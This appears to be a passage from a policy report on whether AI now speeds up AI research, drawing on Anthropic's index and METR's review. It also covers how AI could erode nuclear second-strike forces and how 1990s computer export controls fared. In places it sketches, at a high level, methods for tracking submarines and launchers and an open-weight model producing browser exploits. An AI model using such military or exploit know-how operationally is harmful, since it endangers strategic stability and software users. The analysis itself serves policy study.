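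### What the companies have measured

Public benchmarks measure what models can do, but not how much they speed up AI development. Evidence about that effect has to come from inside AI companies, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was at AL5.

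Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work comes from its own models, which rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise since February is probably too large to be a rating error, but the 26% figure is less certain.

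The index is also a poor measure of research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the bottleneck because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days while people set the priorities. This was OpenAI's own judgement, and more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing a day on coding agents in February to about $600 a day in late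 August. The chart shows that researchers use agents much more, but it does not measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. In a September post criticising talk of an intelligence explosion, the writer Ramez Naam read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

Outside tests also suggest that agents are better at carrying out research than at directing it. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to say how often agents fail, and newer models might do better.

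METR tested a narrower skill using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, though it stressed that this figure was uncertain. It then let six AI models, working separately, spend up to $10,000 trying to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, that would buy an improvement of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick only the lowest apples. If the comparison holds, adding more agents would help only briefly, until the easy improvements ran out.

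### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to staff and to data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

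Progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with much uncertainty. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

METR cautioned that the index may overstate the improvement in general ability because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed it up further, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

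Employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, had warned that such surveys are hard to calibrate.

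AI assistants can double the speed of research without starting a self-sustaining loop, because the speed can rise to a new level and stay there. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep speeding up even if Anthropic stopped hiring and adding chips. A company in a race is unlikely to test this by stopping both.

Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

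Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, according to the website Globaia. Anthropic estimates that it used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety during one week in July. A government that, like Amodei, wanted a lead to give developers time for safety would want someone independent to check this figure.

### Choosing a trigger

A government could watch the speed of progress, the share of research that AI does without people, or the gap between companies' internal and released models.

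| Possible trigger | Latest reading at Anthropic | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at least twice as fast as before, and sustained | About 2 times the earlier pace in October 2026 (range 1.3 to 3) | METR, from company data |
| Share of research done without people | None in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Gap between internal and released models | Three unreleased models, trained between July and October 2026 | Anthropic told METR |

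The speed of progress is the most useful of these because it directly affects how fast a lead could grow. But METR's range extends from well below 2 to well above it, so a government that required proof of a twofold speed-up would not yet act, while one that acted on the best estimate might. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its September system card, a technical report on a new model, and put the speed-up at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. A government would need to choose the index and comparison period and define "sustained" in advance. It might, for example, require two readings six months apart, each with a confidence interval entirely above 1.5.

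The share of research done without people would probably be a late warning. METR's earlier review criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By November, METR's estimate of the speed-up had reached a factor of about 2, although Anthropic had reported no fully autonomous research in August. The AL4 share rises sooner, but it depends on each company's definition, so a share of 26% at one company might be 15% or 40% under another's definition.

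The gap between internal and released models matters mainly because it hides progress from outsiders. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, a company that holds back a model for three months hides about 3.5 points of progress, or 7 if the pace doubles. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included unreleased models. But companies also hold models back for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so a wider gap does not by itself show faster research. A government could ask developers to confidentially report the date and test scores of each large training run, which would show both the gap and the speed of progress.

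A trigger can justify denial without proving that a superweapon is coming. In the break-even model, an official who gives the superweapon view a 10% chance should deny chips only if the rival would need at least 20 months to replace them. If a confirmed twofold speed-up is twice as likely when that view is right as when it is wrong, seeing one should raise the official's estimate to about 18% and lower the minimum replacement time to about 11 months. If the speed-up is five times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 36% and the minimum should fall to about six months. Someone who expects methods to improve quickly whether or not the superweapon view is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor might, should change their estimate much less.

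### Who could check the readings

Anthropic has reasons to emphasise how fast its models are improving, because it favours denying chips to China and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But doing so may also invite regulation. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. It also warned that an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capability) might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

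METR's review is the most thorough outside check so far, but it covered one company, which decided what METR could publish. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September, during that review, Anthropic repeated its plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. Officials could also read unredacted reports in confidence, which would help them decide, but partner governments asked to accept tighter controls still could not check the reasons for them.

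Much of the necessary information would be easy to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how much of AI research spending goes to capital rather than people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected compute to help most, chip controls would probably slow a rival's automated research. If they expected more researchers to help most, AI could soon do that work, and protecting model weights and research secrets would be more urgent.

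The case for denial also depends on how fast Chinese developers are moving, but no comparable measurements exist for them. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had also doubled their pace, the American lead in months might not have grown. Washington would have to infer their speed from intelligence and from released models, which lag behind internal ones.

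## Threats to nuclear second-strike forces

Even a fast-growing lead in AI gives a country limited power over a rival that can still destroy its cities. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, but Washington has little leverage over the issues Moscow cares about most, because Moscow can raise the risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and then gave this example in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think AI will probably not let one nuclear power completely dominate another while deterrence lasts.

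Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. A state that could remove its rival's ability to retaliate could coerce it on almost anything. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes a situation as stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. A state that expects to lose its retaliatory force next year feels that pressure, and might use its weapons, or attack whatever threatens them, while it still can. Analysts often treat the loss of a second strike as the most important military threshold because it invites both coercion and early attack.

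### How the forces survive

Governments protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. An attacker could try to destroy all the weapons at once, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. AI would have to do something different in each case.

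Submarines are the hardest second-strike forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that may pick up a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Its owner could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

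Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting, and often move at night or under cloud. AI could sort through satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. It would only need to narrow down the area where each truck might be, because the attacker would bombard that whole area, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads. Russia and China can build decoys, cover roads with netting or make the trucks drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

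Silos are fixed targets, and accurate missiles made them vulnerable before today's AI existed. The Belfer Center brief estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. At the 2017 rate, if an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, about two silos would survive on average, assuming each warhead's chance is independent. But the owner may launch its missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. To prevent this, AI would have to help delay or confuse the warning.

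Missile defence could stop some of the missiles that survive a first strike. An interceptor must distinguish a warhead from much cheaper decoys, then hit it while it travels at about twenty times the speed of sound. AI could help with both tasks, but it would need reliable data on decoys, which rivals have reason to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy cited a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

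Nuclear command systems detect an attack and carry the order to retaliate. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and even a short disruption could give an attacker time to find other weapons. But a disruption might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff stopped responding.

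### The submarine arithmetic

Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If the chance for each submarine is 90%, the chance of destroying all five rises to about 59%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99% chance against each. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

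The chances of destroying each submarine are not independent, because a sensor that reveals one would probably reveal others of the same design. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new sensor works. If it does, the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, and if it does not, a 5% chance. The average chance per submarine is still 50%, but the chance of losing all five rises from 3%, if the chances were independent, to about 39%. The chance that all five survive rises by the same amount.

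An attacker that knew the sensor worked would have a 77% chance of destroying all five submarines. It could partly test the sensor on its own submarines or by quietly following its rival's, but it could not learn how the rival's submarines would behave in a war, or whether the rival had noticed and prepared decoys.

The attacker must also destroy the rival's other nuclear forces. If the rival had 100 mobile launchers, each with an independent 99% chance of being destroyed, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The chance of destroying every submarine and every launcher would then be about 28%, even with a working sensor.

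Analysts disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy an entire arsenal. Academic theories of mutual assured destruction generally hold that a strike that destroyed 90% of a large arsenal would still be suicidal. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimistic side of the debate as holding that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. American policy has long also aimed at damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A workshop summary from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR (2026)) confirms that the United States still keeps forces for this purpose. For those who accept damage limitation, AI could become dangerous, or useful, long before it could expose every submarine.

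### The debate on AI and mutual assured destruction

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better accuracy and sensors were already making arsenals more vulnerable to counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. They pointed out that the United States had at times tracked every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They thought the most powerful countries could still protect their weapons, but that weaker ones with small arsenals would struggle. They wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

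Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike practical. An attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, and a president might not believe an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was. They accept that AI could open temporary windows of vulnerability if it improved faster than rivals adapted. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even then the United States could not have destroyed all the Soviet forces.

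Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* came out in 2023, has written, according to Lalwani, that AI could plan military deception well enough to offset better surveillance. A 2019 article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks called such planners "fog of war machines". They would feed an enemy's sensors data that neither people nor AI could interpret. They might also add signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy could never collect clean examples to train a detector.

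Recent studies mostly support those who doubt that new technology will make submarines easy to track. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found a real but gradual improvement only in AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the same technologies can protect missile submarines or threaten them. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, however, think a combination of technologies could track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers persistently, though new technologies could also improve deception and communications.

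These forecasts could be wrong if AI greatly speeds up science. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so the following decade would bring a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea, sensing science would have reached a level otherwise expected fifty years after that submarine's retirement.

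Pruet and colleagues describe one possible route to this threat as an illustration, not a forecast. In their scenario, AI helps discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which makes very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. The scenario also assumes a speed-up five times METR's best estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's model development, even though researchers in this field must test equipment in the ocean.

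The scenario also assumes that AI speeds up only the search for submarines. If AI improved quieting and decoys just as fast, the contest might stay fairly even. The hider would still have to work with hulls that last for decades and take longer to replace than software takes to update. But the searcher would have to build a sensor network, partly in waters that its rival patrols.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a stronger case that an AI lead could break deterrence. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the leading country's military hardware might cost a tenth as much by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford satellites that scan the oceans with radar and lasers, underwater drones, and tens of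 thousands of interceptors in orbit.

AI would have to cut the cost of interceptors sharply to make missile defence cheaper than attack. In one of Pimpale's examples, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add missiles. A tenfold saving would only make the two costs equal, and Pimpale's reversed case, with an interceptor at $100,000, needs a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, the direct cost of what they sold was 31% to 51% of spending. If AI made everything else free, that direct cost would still have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths to cut total spending tenfold.

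### Survivability as an indicator

Very few people can judge whether a nuclear force would survive a first strike. Governments keep secret where their submarines go and how well they can track a rival's. An official who had evidence that a rival's force was vulnerable could not publish it to persuade Congress or allies, because the rival would then change its methods.

A breakthrough might also leave no outward sign. If American analysts used AI to find Chinese submarines in data they had already collected, Beijing might not know. Pruet and colleagues warn that rivals may be unable to see discoveries made inside a data centre. Large construction projects are easier to watch. For example, Pimpale reports that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

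Officials can also misjudge the evidence they have. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people overestimate how well a new technology works, followed by "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. He considers the use of AI in nuclear forces too recent to assess from evidence. Fear alone can still be dangerous. In 2018, Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* reported that a group convened by RAND had warned that countries might take drastic steps if AI convinced them that their forces were vulnerable.

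| Possible sign | When it would appear | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor finds submarines in trials | Early, but in secret | Whether it works against countermeasures |
| A country builds many ocean-scanning satellites or underwater drones | Probably years before the system is complete | Whether they could track every submarine at once |
| A country puts thousands of interceptors in orbit | Probably years before the system is complete | Whether they could distinguish warheads from decoys |
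| A rival disperses its launchers, builds more warheads or lets lower-ranking officers launch them | After the rival becomes afraid | Whether its fear is justified |

A government that waits for proof of a threat will probably act too late, but responding to every promising trial would often mean acting unnecessarily. The construction of satellites, drones and interceptors is the best candidate for a public indicator because other countries can count them. It should prompt a review of chip policy rather than an automatic change.

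### From a threat to denial

If officials had good evidence that AI would soon expose missile submarines, the case for denying compute would depend on whose submarines were at risk. If Chinese AI threatened the American fleet, slowing Chinese research would help protect America's ability to retaliate. The Hoover Institution says the United States has fourteen missile submarines and considers American submarines still quite good at evading Chinese detection. They also have direct access to the open ocean from both coasts.

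While the United States leads in AI, China's smaller arsenal is more likely to be vulnerable to a first strike. If the AI gap already threatened China's ability to retaliate, denying it compute would widen that gap. An American official who believed in damage limitation might welcome this, but Beijing would have reason to build more warheads, prepare to launch on warning, or sabotage American AI, the response Hendrycks and colleagues expect under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

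Pruet and colleagues use a simple two-country scenario to show when this danger is greatest. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI suddenly brings decisive advantages, that country has a much stronger reason to attack first. A country is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to respond. Evidence of an abrupt breakthrough therefore makes a lead more valuable, but also makes it riskier to try to extend that lead.

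The break-even model leaves out the risk that denial leads to nuclear war. If the superweapon view has a 10% chance of being right and a rival needs two years on average to find a substitute, three years of denial bring a gain of about 22.5 and a loss of 20, for a net gain of about 2.5. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000, ten times the value of a year's lead if the superweapon view is right. Denial would then lose its net gain if it raised the chance of war by a quarter of a percentage point. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of war, but leaving the risk out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

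Chips might also be the wrong thing to withhold, because sonar processing is a specialised task, and some specialised military AI, such as the small models Ukraine uses, runs on modest computers. Keeping sonar recordings and sensor designs secret might slow a rival more. Chip controls fit OpenAI's scenario better, because in that scenario large general models speed up the underlying science.

Arms control could address the threat more directly, but cutting warheads alone might make it worse. The Belfer Center explains that fewer weapons give an attacker fewer targets, while the attacker's sensors, interceptors and conventional missiles keep improving. A treaty could instead limit those systems. Pimpale suggests capping satellite constellations, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but doubts that a leading country would accept limits that helped only its rival. The leading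 country might accept them if it feared a desperate rival more than it valued the ability to disarm one.

Some measures would not require the leader to give up its lead. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that nuclear states commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, discuss automatic "firebreaks" against AI-driven escalation, and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control in November 2024. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Kimball wrote in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China since then. The action plan for strategic stability that Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen could include these measures.

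Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces, which gives Washington a reason to want Beijing to feel secure. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be an error. A frightened government might automate that judgement to save a few minutes, or its officers might trust a machine too much to question it.

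Decoys, quieter submarines and sturdier command networks would protect America's ability to retaliate without making China's less secure. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception and cyber resilience. If there were evidence that Chinese AI threatened American submarines, the United States should therefore first protect them better. The case for denying China compute would be strongest if Chinese researchers could defeat each improvement faster than the navy could install the next.

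## When chips and models become too common to deny

Denying a rival a technology, however dangerous, achieves little if the rival can get it elsewhere. American officials faced this problem with computers in the 1990s. Powerful computers are useful for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and processing sonar, so Washington had restricted computer exports since early in the Cold War. From 1984 it coordinated its limits on supercomputers with Japan, the other main manufacturer. Ordinary computers then improved so quickly that they kept exceeding the limits.

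### The computer controls of the 1990s

In 1995, the Commerce Department paid for a study of where to set the limit. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, found that the policy rested on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
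3. Governments can control the computers.

Without the first two, controls have no purpose. Without the third, they cannot work.

The study turned the premises into a test with two bounds, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that countries of concern can get whatever Washington does, either because they make it themselves or because there are too many sellers to police. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding important military use above that level. A sensible limit lies between the two, but if no important military use lies above the lower bound, no limit makes sense.

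In mid-1995, the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of weapons research tasks needed at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would put the least demanding research tasks beyond control, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They therefore wanted officials to recalculate both bounds at least once a year.

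The computing power needed for a given task also falls as programmers find better methods, so controls stay useful only if new, more demanding military tasks keep appearing. The study tentatively concluded that most national security uses were already possible on computers whose spread nobody could control, or would be by 2000.

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the changes President Bill Clinton announced in October 1995. The table shows how the limits rose, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

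| Date | Level above which exports needed a licence (Mtops) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputer exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputer exports generally |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for anyone | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and others |
| Announced July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians | The same group |
| Announced August 2000 | 28,000 | The same group |
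| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same group |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same group |

The export limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. The last increase reportedly came because a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium chips reached about 190,000 Mtops. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many exceeded the 1996 limits for all buyers in China.

Computers also reached weapons and military research sites despite export controls. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiation, it moved them to a commercial computing centre. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and went back to the United States in 1997.

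Congress responded to these fears with a 1997 law that required inspections after delivery. The law also made the president report to Congress and wait six months before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice. By January 2002, the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, including some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. Clinton had said a year earlier that he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard remained, but the law still required them.

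Goodman and colleagues had also foreseen that controls would fail if companies stopped building single powerful machines and instead sold uncontrollable parts that buyers could combine. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already linking weaker computers together.

AI chips are easier to control than personal computers were in one respect, because one firm dominates the AI chip market, whereas dozens of independent companies sold personal computers. But buyers have always combined AI chips in large numbers, so limiting the power of each chip cannot limit how much computing power a country accumulates.

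### The foreign availability test

American export rules contain a similar test, called foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lists four criteria: a country can actually obtain an item similar to the controlled one, the source is outside the United States, the quantity is sufficient, and the quality is comparable. Items that a country makes for itself count.

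A company that BIS has refused a licence can submit evidence that the item is available abroad and request an assessment. The commerce secretary then has four months to decide. If the secretary finds that it is available, the secretary must approve the licence or lift the control, unless there is a foreign policy reason not to or the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. A president who overrides the finding must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to end the supply.

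The procedure probably has little legal force over AI chips. It covers only items controlled for national security, and BIS placed its main AI chip controls under regional stability instead. Congress also repealed much of the act behind the procedure in 2018, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, although the procedure was still in BIS's regulations in June 2026. The 2018 law includes a looser principle, that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective".

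The four questions are still useful. A "sufficient" quantity is enough to defeat the control's purpose, which for a country such as China the rules define as enough to meet its military needs. A few thousand ordinary chips might be enough for drones like Ukraine's, while an attempt to reach superintelligence could need hundreds of thousands of much better ones. Whether a supply is sufficient therefore depends on which use officials want to prevent.

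### How many chips China can make

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated about 800,000. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but the fourfold gap between these estimates shows how hard that output is to measure from outside.

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a peak speed of about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,800. That is about 80% of an H100's TPP and about 36% of a Blackwell B200's. Based on Kessler's figure, Huawei's 2025 output would equal about 160,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November 2026 had almost four times the processing power of that output.

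If a developer ran 910Cs at a third of their peak speed for 100 days, a reasonably good result, it would need about 1,800 chips to train a model with as much computation as DeepSeek's V3.2 and about 217,000 for one with as much as xAI's Grok 4. On Kessler's figure, Huawei could supply a hundred runs of the first size in a year, but not even one of the second. By the 1995 test, chip controls could no longer prevent a model like V3.2, but they could still make one like Grok 4 very difficult to train.

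Production also depends on foreign supplies. Without EUV scanners, SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes advanced chips by exposing some layers several times on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese designer it suspected of passing its dies to Huawei. Chips that use such dies show that the export controls have gaps, but they are weak evidence of what China could make by itself.

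High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers in December 2024 could supply at most 875,000 chips. They would last more than four years at 200,000 chips a year, but only about thirteen months at 800,000. After that, Huawei would need Chinese memory or a new foreign source, so a jump in output could be temporary.

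China's own chips probably do not yet pass the foreign availability test for frontier training, if Chinese output is a tenth of American output, as the estimates Patel cited suggest. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports do not show that domestic supply is sufficient, because a government may accept a shortage for a few years to help its own chipmakers grow.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling can add about as much as domestic production. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those chips were as powerful as the H100, the middle estimate would be close to Kessler's figure for Huawei's output. But the range is so wide that smuggling could have been either a minor source of new AI chips for China or its largest.

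Rented compute is easier to trace than smuggled chips, because data centres are large, their owners know who pays them, and the chips stay in one place. Imports by Malaysia and its neighbours were a visible warning years before the November 2026 rule. It is harder to tell how much of a foreign data centre's capacity Chinese customers use, but the records the rule now requires should help.

Smuggled and rented chips depend on production outside China. If the United States and its allies stopped a smuggling network or refused a data centre new chips, China's supply would shrink. The United States has no similar way to stop a Chinese factory that uses Chinese tools, memory and designs.

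### Cheaper models, open weights and distillation

Models become common much faster than chips do. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 compared the prices of using models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The lowest price fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Better methods, cheaper chips and competition all contributed, so the computation needed probably fell by less than the price.

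The capabilities of a frontier model from two years ago are now available at a small fraction of their original cost, a decline that resembles the falling power requirements of the 1990s. Users who need today's best model benefit much less from this decline.

A developer loses all control of a model once it publishes the weights, and many companies now do so. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling for American open models to be the best in the world. The following month, IFM, an Abu Dhabi institute, released six models along with the data and methods used to build them, as Marchandon reported for Reuters. Other researchers can use these to retrace the models' development, which they cannot do with weights alone. Even if a government persuaded every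 American company to stop publishing models, it would still face Chinese and Emirati releases.

Distillation also makes capabilities common. In January 2025, DeepSeek described using about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from its own R1 model, to teach step-by-step reasoning to six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The weaker model learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error, which saves much of the computation. However, the strong model must already exist, and the developer must be able to use it.

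Whether a model passes the four-question test for foreign availability depends mostly on its quality. Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from outside the United States, anyone can download it, and a country can make as many copies as it needs. But Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at web programming. Commey similarly argues that substitutes may be adequate for finding software weaknesses but not for carrying out a whole attack unaided. Officials would therefore have to apply the test to one capability at a time.

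Some dangerous capabilities are already cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Withholding an American model would not have prevented these attacks, but sending users the fixes sooner might have.

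### A limit that rose with open weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to writing the 1995 test into law for models. It set a presumption of denial for applications to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, even if it had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that BIS compared models by the number of operations used to train them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the exemption as letting the limit "float upwards" with open-weight releases. If a company published a model trained on 4 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below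 that figure would become exempt without any decision by BIS.

This was a full trigger and avoided the long reviews of the 1990s. Developers could judge for themselves whether a model was exempt, or ask BIS. The limit could not fall, which was reasonable because nobody can take back a published model.

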